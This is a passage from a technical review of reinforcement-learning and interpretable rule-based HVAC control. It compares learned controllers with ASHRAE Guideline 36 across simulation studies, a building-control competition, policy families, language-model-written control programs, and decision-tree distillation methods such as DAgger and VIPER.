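Simulations disagree about whether RL beats Guideline 36. *Benchmarking high performance HVAC Rule-Based controls with advanced intelligent Controllers* (Lu, Fu and O'Neill, 2023) compared the two in a multi-zone building and found them about equal in energy use and comfort. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Comparison study of high-performance rule-based HVAC control* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), reached the same result. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers replaced the Guideline 36 rules that choose the supply air temperature and duct pressure setpoints with an RL agent. They simulated a five-zone office in Chicago for one week of high load and one of mild load. The test was short, but it isolates what learning adds to supervisory control because the agent controlled the same two setpoints as the rules it replaced.

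Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, report savings of up to 17% over Guideline 36. Every 15 minutes, their agent sets the fan speed, the outdoor and return air dampers and the coil valve directly rather than through setpoints, while the VAV boxes continue to follow Guideline 36. The simulated building, which has four classrooms and a corridor, is modeled on a real building in Turin but has a central air handler that the real one lacks.

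Savino and colleagues suggest that the level of control explains the disagreement. They think choosing good setpoints may not be enough, because the local loops that track them need retuning as conditions change. Their results partly test this idea. They trained two agents that commanded the same devices. One observed the temperature of every zone, and the other observed only two totals, one for how far the zones were above the comfort band and one for how far below. They trained both agents on a timetable with people present from 08:00 to 19:45, then also tested them on two shorter timetables without retraining. The table gives electricity use under Guideline 36 and each agent's difference from it, calculated from the published totals.

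| Season and timetable | Guideline 36 | Agent observing each zone | Agent observing totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, full day (as trained) | 30,149 kWh | −15.9% | −14.4% |
| Winter, afternoons only | 14,815 kWh | +3.9% | −0.4% |
| Winter, mornings only | 16,885 kWh | −3.8% | +0.7% |
| Summer, full day (as trained) | 4,047 kWh | −17.4% | −17.3% |
| Summer, afternoons only | 1,991 kWh | −18.9% | +9.8% |
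| Summer, mornings only | 1,143 kWh | −16.3% | −10.4% |

In winter the agents' savings nearly disappear once the timetable changes. This may be partly because the team recalibrated Guideline 36 by hand for each new timetable. The agents needed no manual recalibration, which is a practical advantage even where they saved no energy. On summer afternoons, one agent uses 19% less electricity than Guideline 36 and the other uses 10% more. Both control the same fan, dampers and valve, so direct control does not guarantee a saving.

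The source of the winter saving also counts against the explanation. Under Guideline 36, the electric reheat coils in the VAV boxes used 82% of the electricity. The agent with observations from each zone used the heat pump to warm the air centrally, which delivers more heat per unit of electricity than a resistance coil. It used 984 kWh more for the heat pump and 5,831 kWh less for reheat. Guideline 36 kept the supply air at a nearly constant temperature. A supervisory controller could have made much the same change by raising the supply air setpoint and starting the plant earlier, and an engineer could write a rule for this.

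Other differences between the studies, such as climate, could account for a gap of this size. In *On-policy learning-based deep reinforcement learning assessment for building control*, Lee, Rahman and colleagues (2022) found that RL used about 4% to 22% less energy, depending on the location, than their baselines, which included Guideline 36 rules. They also cautioned that RL needs to take account of hardware lifetimes, which energy figures leave out.

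The 17% figure also has problems. Savino and colleagues adjusted the weights in the reward by trial and error and stopped once the agents were saving about 17% with acceptable comfort, so the figure partly reflects when they stopped. They trained the agents on January and July, then tested them on January through February and June 20 through August 20 with the same weather data, so about half the test days were also training days. Comfort also differed slightly. In summer the agents let temperatures leave the band slightly more often than Guideline 36 did, mainly in the corridor, while in winter Guideline 36 sometimes let carbon dioxide rise above 1,600 parts per million early in the day.

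A proper test would give two agents the same plant, observations, operating hours and reward, and let one choose setpoints while the other commands the devices. Savino and colleagues propose a similar comparison as future work. Until someone runs it, the level of control is one of several possible explanations, and the 17% alone gives an owner little reason to accept the extra risk of direct control.

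### The Smart Buildings Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine learning conference, tests controllers on buildings their developers have never seen. According to Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, participants receive six simulated office buildings for training, and the organizers evaluate each entry on six hidden buildings in five new climates. Each of the 30 runs lasts 30 simulated days. At every five-minute step the reward is

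$$r = 0.6\,p - 0.2\,c - 0.2\,e$$

where $c$ is energy cost, $e$ is carbon emissions, and $p$ is zero when every occupied zone is comfortable and negative otherwise. The final score is the average size of this loss, so lower is better. A perfect score of zero would mean full comfort with no energy use.

The organizers supply four simple controllers for comparison, but none follows Guideline 36, so Shieh and Fu wrote a basic Guideline 36 controller and a tuned one. They compared both with their own adaptive controller, which uses a small equation for each zone rather than a neural network. The equation predicts the zone's next temperature from the weather, the heat delivered and the neighboring zones. Its six coefficients start from the floor plan, and the controller corrects them every five minutes as measurements arrive. The controller then calculates how much heat each zone needs to stay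 comfortable and which device commands will deliver it at low cost.

Shieh and Fu generated three sets of six buildings, with three weather periods for each building. They used the validation set and the stress set, which has harsher weather, to choose between versions of their controller. They built the holdout set after finalizing all the versions and scored each controller on it once.

| Controller | Validation | Stress | Holdout |
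|---|---|---|---|
| Best-equipped starter-kit controller | 0.0341 | 0.1013 | 0.0421 |
| Guideline 36, basic | 0.0074 | 0.0227 | 0.0067 |
| Guideline 36, tuned | 0.0055 | 0.0168 | 0.0048 |
| Adaptive controller | 0.0050 | 0.0161 | 0.0040 |
| Adaptive ÷ tuned Guideline 36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| The same, with 5 °C frost protection on both | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The adaptive controller lowers the score by 84% to 90% compared with the starter-kit controller, but by 4% to 17% compared with the tuned Guideline 36. Standard rules can therefore provide most of its apparent benefit. Tuning those rules, which included adding new ones such as holiday detection, lowered their score by 26% to 28%, a larger reduction than the adaptive controller added afterward. Discomfort made up only about 2% of the score for an earlier version of the adaptive controller, so these percentages mostly reflect energy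 cost and carbon.

The adaptive controller still beat the tuned rules in 53 of 54 runs, with the widest margin on the holdout set, the cleanest of the three tests. This is good evidence of a real gain within this family of simulated buildings. The same work also shows why unseen weather matters. Settings found by an automated search improved all 18 validation runs but made the stress-set score 4% worse, almost entirely because of one January in Duluth, Minnesota, so Shieh and Fu reversed part of the change.

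### Cold rooms and unbilled heat

The challenge's score does not penalize any temperature in an empty building, and the simulator does not model freezing. In the coldest run, a January in Fairbanks, Alaska, the adaptive controller let one empty zone fall to −30.3 °C, which would have burst pipes in a real building. The starter-kit controller kept every zone at or above 2.2 °C, but it used more than two and a half times as much boiler heat.

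The tuned Guideline 36 controller had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The basic version keeps empty rooms at 12 °C or above, but the tuned version lowers that limit to −3 °C in very cold weather. So tuning a readable policy against a flawed score can also produce bad rules. This one was easy to find and repair because the limit is a single number. Shieh and Fu raised it to 5 °C and changed nothing else.

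They also added a 5 °C target to the adaptive controller. With frost protection on both, its margin over the tuned rules on the stress set shrank from 4.1% to 1.4%, and it did slightly worse than the rules in one of the six buildings. The remaining margin slightly overstates its advantage, because 5 °C is only a target for the adaptive controller but a firm limit for the rules. In the Fairbanks run, the coldest zone still fell to 1.6 °C. On the other two sets, where extreme cold is less common, the margins stayed at 9% and 16%.

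The simulator also contains a billing error. It charges for boiler gas according to the hot-water setpoint, but the reheat coils draw heat at the actual temperature of the water in the tank. A controller can therefore heat the tank, lower the setpoint and then use the hot water without paying for all of it. The adaptive controller in the table avoids this by keeping the setpoint at its maximum. When Shieh and Fu let an earlier version use the error, its validation score improved by 22%, a larger gain than the adaptive controller's margin over tuned Guideline 36 on any of the three sets. Their team has submitted other entries that use the error, but none of the results in the table come from those.

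RL training in this simulator would reward the same trick, and a good score would not rule it out. An engineer reading the rules might notice one that lowers the hot-water setpoint whenever the tank is hot, and ask what it is for. With a neural network, the surest check is to correct the simulator and see whether the score gets worse. The organizers aim to use a corrected simulator for the final verification.

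Air quality is another omission. Shieh and Fu also tried their adaptive controller in BOPTEST, a separate simulator that reports carbon dioxide levels. They added ventilation controls to manage air quality, but the building still exceeded the simulator's carbon dioxide limit in both winter tests, although the building's original controller had kept it within the limit. The adaptive controller used 20% and 33% less energy than the original in those tests, but an owner could not count all of that as a saving at equal comfort.

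The challenge may yet show that learned controllers can do much better. On November 10, 2026, the leading team's public score was 0.0047, less than half the tuned Guideline 36 controller's 0.0104 on the same leaderboard. Nobody outside that team can tell how much of the difference comes from better control and how much from cold rooms or unbilled heat. Final results are not yet available because the deadline is January 15, 2027. To estimate $g$ from the final results, someone will have to run a tuned Guideline 36 controller on the same hidden buildings, with the billing corrected and a frost limit on every entry. The organizers also plan live trials of top entries at four real sites.

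## Choose the form the learned policy may take

The seven rules for the Turin office and the small equations that narrowly beat tuned Guideline 36 in simulation are both readable, but they take very different forms. A developer has to choose the form before training begins. The six policy families below are ordered from most to least restricted. The numbers in the examples are made up unless they come from a named study.

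### Learned numbers in familiar rules

The narrowest choice keeps a standard sequence and lets a learning program set only its parameters. For the duct pressure reset, the engineer might read:

```
Every 2 min: lower the pressure setpoint by 8 Pa.
If requests > 3: also raise it by 14 Pa per request above 3, at most 40 Pa.
```

Anyone who knows trim-and-respond can read this policy and compare each number with the default. Like the standard sequence, it has memory but does not use forecasts, so it responds to a hot afternoon only after the dampers open and the zones send requests. An existing BAS needs no new logic to run it. In *Experimental Comparison of Commercial Implementations of Guideline 36 and Legacy Controller Sequences*, Pertzborn and Galler (2026) ran commercial versions of Guideline 36 on laboratory equipment coupled to a simulated building.

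A learned setpoint curve or schedule gives the training program slightly more freedom:

```
Supply air: 17 °C if 12 °C or colder outdoors, 12 °C if 22 °C or warmer, straight line between.
Plant start: 05:20 on Mondays, 06:10 on other weekdays.
```

The curve moves the setpoint smoothly, and most BAS products already offer outdoor resets and time schedules. But because its only input is outdoor temperature, it gives the same setpoint on a hot day whether the building is full or empty. It doesn't use past readings, and it accounts for coming weather only if the developer replaces the present outdoor temperature with a forecast. These limits may matter less than they seem, since a curve and an earlier start could probably capture part of the winter saving that Savino and colleagues found.

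### Small decision trees

A decision tree combines several measurements by testing them one at a time. Two of the Turin rules for chilled water, written out, are:

```
If supply air < 13 °C and core damper > 68% open: water setpoint 11.0 °C.
If supply air ≥ 14.5 °C and east zone ≤ 24 °C: water setpoint 14.0 °C.
```

A decision tree can take a forecast as an input, as three of the Turin rules do. It has no memory unless the developer adds a past value, such as the previous setpoint, to its inputs. An existing building automation system can run the tree with ordinary comparisons and switches.

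A decision tree's main weakness is that its commands jump. With the core damper at 70% and the east zone at 23.5 °C, the Turin tree sets the water to 11 °C when the supply air is at 12.9 °C and to 13 °C when it is at 13.0 °C. If the supply air hovers around that threshold, the water setpoint changes by two degrees at every crossing. An engineer can add a deadband or limit how fast the setpoint may change, but either adds logic to audit.

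Trees also grow quickly. Each level of tests doubles the number of leaves, so a full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves, which is 16 at depth 4 and 1,024 at depth 10. The deeper tree is close in size to the 1,646-leaf tree that An and colleagues built, which is too large to audit. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) cites accounts from the 1980s of an early chess program that gave complete explanations in the form of a complex decision tree, which chess experts had difficulty understanding.

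One remedy is pruning, which removes tests that make little difference. If two neighboring leaves set the water to 12.0 °C and 12.1 °C, merging them removes a test with almost no loss in performance. Another is to avoid growing the extra branches. Roth and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a single leaf and splits it only when the estimated gain in the policy's reward exceeds a set amount. In a simulated robot navigation task, its trees had roughly a tenth as many nodes as those from an earlier method and earned more reward.

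Both approaches produce lopsided trees, with long branches only where the decision is difficult. The Turin water tree, for example, has up to four tests on a branch but only seven leaves, while a full tree of that depth would have 16.

### Soft trees and what happens when they harden

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, grew lopsided trees to control a heat pump. They started from soft trees, in which a node sends each situation partly down both branches. The share that goes left is

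$$p_L = \sigma\big(\alpha(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ gives each input a weight, $b$ shifts the boundary, $\alpha$ sets how sharp it is, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. A small change in a weight changes the output slightly, so the training methods for neural networks also work here. But every node mixes all the inputs, which makes a soft tree hard to read. After training, the developer hardens it by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node and making the test yes-or-no.

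The heat pump trees chose among five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lower comfort limit. The algorithm trained one node at a time, splitting the leaf that differed most from a trained network. Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared the resulting lopsided trees, with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, to full trees of the same sizes, which have depths of 2 to 5. Given enough tests, the lopsided trees came closer than the full trees to the network's reward. The evidence comes from one simulated building and 14 test days, and the paper reports the results only as box plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. The researchers also assumed that trees with fewer nodes are easier to read, but did not test this with people.

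Hardening can make a policy perform much worse. Paleja, Niu and colleagues report in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control* that a soft tree with eight leaves scored 226 in a simulated lunar landing and −452 after hardening. In a lane-keeping task, the score fell from 465 to −43,526. An owner should therefore ask for the hardened tree's energy and comfort results, because the building will run that version.

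### Formulas inside a tree

Instead of a fixed command, each leaf can hold a formula:

```
If outdoors > 24 °C: water setpoint = 13.0 − 0.4 × (east zone − 23.5)
Otherwise: water setpoint = 14.5 − 0.2 × (outdoors − 15)
```

The command now varies smoothly within each leaf, although it can still jump at 24 °C. One formula can replace many leaves that each give a fixed command. Paleja and colleagues measured this in the lunar landing task, using trees that test one variable at each node. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

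| Policy | Leaves | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, fixed commands | 32 | 157 | 192 |
| Tree, formulas with one input | 8 | 69 | 190 |
| Tree, formulas with two inputs | 8 | 101 | 258 |
| Tree, formulas with three inputs | 8 | 133 | 276 |
| Tree, formulas with all inputs | 8 | 165 | 301 |
| Large neural network | – | 68,610 | 299 |

Eight one-input formulas did as well as 32 fixed commands, and adding a second input to each formula improved performance the most. The tree that used every input in every formula matched the network but was the hardest tree to read. Two inputs per formula seems a sensible starting point, though results from a lander are a poor guide to how many inputs a building controller needs.

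The formulas can also be nonlinear. In *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, Mitrai (2025) fitted a decision tree with such formulas to a controller for a chemical reactor. The tree controlled the simulated reactor about as well as the original controller.

Some trees test weighted sums instead of single variables, such as "0.7 × west zone + 0.3 × outdoors > 26." One such test can replace several single-variable tests, but a commissioning agent then has to force a combination of readings to cross the boundary. If the inputs include temperatures and damper positions, the sum adds degrees to percentages and has no physical meaning. A BAS can calculate either kind of test, so the reason to keep the tests simple is to help the people who read the policy.

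### Short programs and planners

A short program can store values and treat many zones alike:

```
warmth = sum over all zones of max(0, zone temperature − 24)
water setpoint = last setpoint + 0.1 − 0.3 × warmth, kept between 11 and 14 °C
```

These two lines apply to five zones or fifty, whereas a tree would need separate tests for each zone. The program has memory and acts smoothly. It can read a forecast, but it uses the forecast well only if someone has written a rule for doing so. A program can also become too long to audit, and stored values make even a short one harder to predict, as they do with trim-and-respond.

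A field-programmable BAS controller can run a program like this, but each manufacturer has its own language. Wetter and colleagues developed the Control Description Language (CDL) for HVAC sequences. OpenBuildingControl's *Code Generation* describes an intermediate file format from which a controls company can translate CDL into its own product's language. *CDL-PLC translator*, by Walther, Wetter and colleagues, presents a tool that converts CDL into a standard format for industrial controllers. A developer who restricts a learned program to CDL's building blocks could therefore translate it to run on existing equipment.

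The least restricted family is a planner, which predicts the effect of possible commands and picks the best:

```
West zone in 1 hour = now + 0.1 × (outdoors − now) − 0.5 × cooling in kW
Every hour: find the cheapest 12-hour cooling plan that keeps the zone at 23–25 °C.
```

Shieh and Fu's adaptive controller belongs to this family. A planner can cool a building before electricity gets expensive without anyone writing a rule for precooling. The coefficients in its model have physical meanings, so an engineer would notice one that implied the room gets colder as the weather gets hotter. An engineer can check the model by hand but usually has to run the program to predict a command, because the planner chooses it by optimizing over many possible plans. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) adds that such models remain understandable only while their complexity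 is manageable, and that building an accurate one and installing its sensors takes significant effort. In *Exploring LLM-Powered Agents for Modeling Thermal Dynamics of Buildings*, Walczak and Bergés (2026) attribute limited adoption to the need for experts to design and calibrate each model.

A planner can be very small. In *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) designed two controllers that need at most two thermal parameters, an indoor temperature reading, and forecasts of prices and occupants' preferred temperatures. In simulations of home cooling, the controllers did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge when the electricity price was flat, and achieved up to 86.6% of that controller's savings when prices changed. An office with five zones sharing one air handler is harder to control, because cooling one zone affects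 what the others receive.

Planners often need a computer outside the BAS to send setpoints to it. *A generic framework and strategies for integrating AI into building automation systems* proposes adding smart control stations for online optimization. The owner then has another device to maintain, and the BAS needs a safe setpoint to use when that device stops responding.

### Training in the readable form

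A developer can train a network and have a tree imitate it, or train the tree directly. Training the tree directly is harder. To train a network, the algorithm repeatedly changes many weights slightly in the direction that improves the reward. A threshold gives no such direction. Moving the Turin damper threshold from 68% to 69% has no effect unless the damper was between those positions during the run, and then the water setpoint jumps. A small change near the root can also affect many leaves.

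Paleja and colleagues avoid this by keeping every test hard while the tree is acting and calculating the updates as if the tests were soft. The tree needs no hardening at the end, so the collapse described above cannot happen. In a simulated traffic task on a multi-lane ring road, a tree with 16 leaves and three inputs per formula scored 1,281. A network with 3,266 parameters scored 1,240, and one with 83,458 scored 1,012. The larger network's scores varied widely between training runs, so some of the tree's lead over it is due to unreliable training. On a figure-eight road, the larger network scored slightly higher than the trees trained this way.

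Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, rebuild the tree instead of adjusting it. The current tree runs in the simulator for 10,000 steps, and a neural network used only in training estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate how the probability of each action should change, fits a new tree to the changed probabilities, and keeps it only if the training objective improves.

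With at most 16 leaves, these directly trained trees balanced a pole as well as a network, scoring 494 against 493. On a pendulum task they scored −628, much worse than the network's −149. A tree that imitated a network scored −207 on the same task, so training directly is not always better than imitating. In 4 of 17 tasks, one of the two kinds of tree beat both networks in the comparison.

Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, in *In Search of Trees*, avoid training altogether and search through every tree up to a chosen size. The result comes with a guarantee that no other tree of that size, using the same list of possible tests, does better from the same starting conditions. The difficulty is the number of trees. With $P$ possible tests, $A$ possible commands and $n$ tests in a tree of fixed shape, there are

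$$P^{\,n} \times A^{\,n+1}$$

candidates. For 50 possible tests, five commands and a tree with three tests, that is about 78 million. Simulating and training on one July took about nine minutes in the Turin study. At that pace, trying every candidate would take more than 1,300 years.

Demirović and colleagues examine each run to find many candidates they can skip. Suppose the root tests whether the supply air is at least 13 °C, and the coolest air that passed the test was at 13.6 °C. Raising the threshold to 13.5 °C would then produce the same run, so the search skips it. This can shorten the search by orders of magnitude, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave 13 years in this example. The method suits a very small tree or a much faster building model. It also requires a deterministic system. A simulated building with a fixed weather file is deterministic, but the guarantee then covers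 only that weather.

### Programs written by language models

A developer can use a language model to propose control programs and a simulator to score them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. An engineer supplies a starting program and a scoring function. The system then repeatedly gives a language model earlier programs and their scores, prompts it for edits, runs the edited program, and stores it with its score.

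Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve produced a seven-line function that scores each machine for a given job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 GB free has $c = 0.8$ and $m = 0.25$, and scores about −4.6. Borg favors the machine with the higher score, which is the first. It scores higher because the formula's two fractions, $c/m$ and $m/c$, have the smallest sum when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so that the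 job uses processors and memory in proportion to what is free.

Novikov and colleagues report that the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources across its data centers. They tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after installation confirmed the simulated result. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the function had been in production for over a year.

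According to Novikov and colleagues, Google chose this approach over deep RL because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the RL alternative, so the performance claim is hard to assess. Google also does not always require readable code in this software. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes compiling a learned model directly into Borg, partly so that it would go through the same tests and rollout as the rest of the scheduler.

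The scoring function ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine. A building owner could get similar protection by letting a learned program choose setpoints only within a fixed safe range.

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs to control the rolling of hot steel, which takes several passes to reach the right thickness. The best program from 52 searches scored 55.5 in simulation, against 41.0 for a hand-written one that the researchers deliberately kept simple. But it exceeded force or torque limits 13 times in 81 test cases, compared with 4 for the hand-written program.

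The best program contains a branch that splits the last reduction into two gentler passes. An earlier line always completes that reduction first, so the branch never runs. An engineer who skimmed the code could easily think the controller takes this precaution.

The program also stalled in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one, it had to remove another 3.400015 mm of steel when the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. It missed the condition for a final pass by 0.000015 mm and selected a 0.5 mm reduction instead. The simulator ignored reductions below 1 mm, so the program kept selecting the same reduction until the run ended. An automated audit had proved that the program would never roll the steel too thin, but it had not checked whether the program would always finish.

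Other 2026 papers apply similar searches to home vehicle charging, traffic signals and fluid flow. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, obtained compact programs whose average reward was lower than that of neural networks. In *Code to Control* (2026), the language model writes the structure of the program and a numerical optimizer sets its constants. This division would suit HVAC, where an engineer could approve the structure once and let the optimizer tune the constants for each building. The paper's experiments also showed that a good revision can lead to a worse one, so the developer has to save the best version.

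The evidence for HVAC itself is thinner. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a workflow in which language models write control modules in CDL. This helps an engineer program a sequence but does not search for a better one. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and judged none ready for industry adoption. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation. The real-building evidence on control came from a trial of about seven and a half weeks in which a language model itself supervised an office's HVAC. That arrangement is a black-box policy even if the model explains each choice, because no fixed rule produces the command. A program that the model writes in advance avoids this problem, as well as the delay of seconds to minutes that Neubauer and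 colleagues found in live use.

### Matching the family to the plant

A developer can begin with the narrowest family of policies that suits the plant, then test a wider one in the same simulation. If a small tree saves 6% over Guideline 36 in the building that spends €40,000 a year on HVAC, and a planner saves 8%, the planner saves another €800 a year. The owner has to pay for the planner's model, extra computer and harder audit out of that €800.

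| Plant feature | Family to try first | Reason | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36 already works, and few staff can maintain new logic | Standard sequence with learned parameters | Operators keep the rules they know | Existing BAS |
| Demand follows outdoor temperature and hours are regular | Setpoint curve or schedule | One or two inputs explain most of the need | Existing BAS |
| Equipment switches between a few stages or modes | Small decision tree | Commands have to jump anyway | Existing BAS |
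| A continuous setpoint depends on two or three measurements | Shallow tree with short formulas at the leaves | Smooth commands need fewer leaves | Existing BAS with arithmetic blocks |
| Many similar zones, or commands that depend on earlier ones | Short program | Loops and stored values replace repeated branches | Programmable BAS controller |
| Changing energy prices, heat storage or a heavy structure that warms slowly | Planner with physical coefficients | Present commands affect costs hours later | Often a separate computer that sends setpoints to the BAS |

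## Turn a trained agent into rules

Distillation avoids the difficulty of training a decision tree directly. The developer trains a neural network, called the teacher, by any method that works, and then fits a model from the chosen policy family, called the student, to the teacher's recorded commands. When the student is a decision tree, this fitting is a routine statistical task.

### The procedure

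A developer can follow six steps:

1. Train the teacher in a simulator.
2. Run the teacher and record each situation it meets along with its command.
3. Fit the student to the records.
4. Let the student run the simulated plant, so that its own commands shape the situations that follow.
5. Look up what the teacher would have commanded in each of those situations, and add the answers to the records.
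6. Fit a new student to all the records and return to step 4.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the student that performed best. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced this loop as DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

The extra rounds take little time when the teacher is a network. In the Turin study, simulating one July took about ten minutes, so five more rounds would take about an hour. But the developer needs both a simulator and a teacher that can be run on new readings. An owner who has only the operating logs of a vendor's controller can fit a student to those logs but can't run the extra rounds.

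### Why recorded decisions are not enough

Most HVAC distillation stops after step 3, according to *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control* (Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Stopping there is a weakness because the records cover only situations the teacher encountered.

If the teacher always cools early enough to keep the west zone below 25 °C, the records contain no afternoon with a hotter west zone. Suppose the student tree makes a small error at 2 p.m., and by 3 p.m. the zone is at 25.5 °C. The records contain no example of what to do at that temperature, so the tree applies whichever leaf its thresholds select, perhaps one fitted to mild afternoons. The zone gets hotter still, and the plant moves further from the recorded conditions.

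Ross and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a run, let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of the teacher's situations in which the student gives a different command. A student fitted only to the teacher's records can then cost up to

$$T^2\epsilon$$

more than the teacher. With 26 half-hourly decisions in a day and $\epsilon$ at 1%, that is 6.8. If errors had no consequences for later decisions, it would be 0.26.

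When the developer measures $\epsilon$ in the situations that the student itself reaches, which is what the loop makes possible, the limit becomes

$$u\,T\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterward. If the teacher can always repair an error at a cost of 2, the limit for the same day is 0.52. Buildings are often forgiving in this way, since a warm room cools once the valve opens. A frozen coil is a different matter, and there $u$ is large and the loop guarantees much less.

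These are worst cases, but Ross and colleagues also saw the effect in practice. They fitted a simple steering rule to a person's driving in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. Adding more laps of the person's driving did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so its records contained no examples of what to do when pressed up against one. The student trained on those records often got stuck there.

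### VIPER and the cost of a wrong command

A tree with seven leaves cannot match a network in every situation, so it matters where the two differ. DAgger counts every mismatch equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proposed an algorithm called VIPER that gives more weight to situations where a mismatch could do more harm.

Many RL methods produce an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from issuing command $a$ in situation $s$ and following the teacher from then on. Let $V(s)$ be the total from following the teacher right away. VIPER gives each situation the weight

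$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is how much the worst available command would cost there. If every command leads to much the same result, the weight is close to zero.

In each round, VIPER runs the latest tree (or the teacher, in the first round) and records the situations it reaches, labeled with the teacher's commands. It then samples a new training set from all the records so far, with probability proportional to each record's weight. CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm, builds the next tree from that set by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the commands. After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that scored best in trial runs. If the teacher provides only a probability for each command, the logarithm of the probability replaces $Q$, so the largest weights go to situations where the teacher gives a command a probability near zero.

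An example with three situations shows how the weights change a tree. Suppose a teacher chooses between cold and warm chilled water, and the developer limits the tree to one test, on the time of day.

| Situation | Records | Teacher's command | Cost of the other command | Records × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00, before people arrive | 6 | Cold | 1 | 6 |
| 10:00, mild morning | 10 | Warm | 1 | 10 |
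| 15:00, sun on the west windows | 4 | Cold | 10 | 40 |

Without weights, CART puts the threshold at 08:30, with cold water before and warm water after. This tree matches 16 of the 20 records. It is wrong only at 15:00, but each of those four errors carries a penalty of 10, for a total of 40.

With weights, the 15:00 records make up 71% (40/56) of the training set on average, up from 20%. CART now puts the threshold at 12:30, with warm water before and cold water after. The new tree is wrong at 07:00, so it matches only 14 of the 20 records, but its six errors cost 6 in total. Fidelity drops from 80% to 70%, but the cost of the errors drops by 85%. A tree with two tests would match all 20 records, so the weights would make no difference.

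Stieger's (2025) thesis, *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports a consistent result for related weights, based on how certain the teacher was and which inputs influenced it. In most cases, weighting did not improve on plain CART, but very shallow trees solved the test problems more consistently with it. Trees that building engineers can read are shallow, so weighting is worth trying.

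Weighting can also make trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays the video game Pong, where a perfect score is 21. A VIPER tree needed 64 leaves to score 20 and 385 to score 21, while a DAgger tree needed 1,730 and 3,984. Gaining the last point made the VIPER tree six times as large, which would not be worthwhile if an engineer had to read it.

VIPER has limits. Its weight depends on the worst command available, even when the student's actual error is mild. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nothing in the algorithm keeps a tree readable.

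### The Turin rules

Razzano and colleagues used a simpler procedure for the five-zone office. They trained a soft actor-critic agent, a type of RL agent whose training favors some randomness so that it keeps exploring, starting with records from ASHRAE's 2006 control sequences. After training, they ran the agent through July, recorded its commands during operating hours, and fitted one tree to each of its three outputs, which gave 22 rules in all. Each leaf holds the average of the agent's commands in the situations that lead to it.

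On average, the trees differed from the agent by 0.75 °C for the water setpoint, 2.4% of the range for the dampers and 5.6% for the valve. The researchers then ran the rules through July and compared them with the agent and two standard sequences.

| Controller | Fan (kWh) | Chiller (kWh) | Total (kWh) | Temperature violations (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 sequences | 213 | 966 | 1,179 | 9.9 |
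| Guideline 36 | 179 | 967 | 1,146 | 14.8 |
| RL agent | 71 | 867 | 938 | 0.6 |
| Extracted rules | 73 | 894 | 967 | 4.1 |

The rules used 3% more electricity than the agent. For an owner, the more useful figure is the share of the gain kept, which is the rules' saving over Guideline 36 divided by the agent's:

$$\frac{1146 - 967}{1146 - 938} = \frac{179}{208} \approx 86\%$$

The owner with a €40,000 HVAC bill gives up €4,000 a year in savings by refusing the network. Rules that keep 86% of the gain would reduce the forgone savings to about €560 a year.

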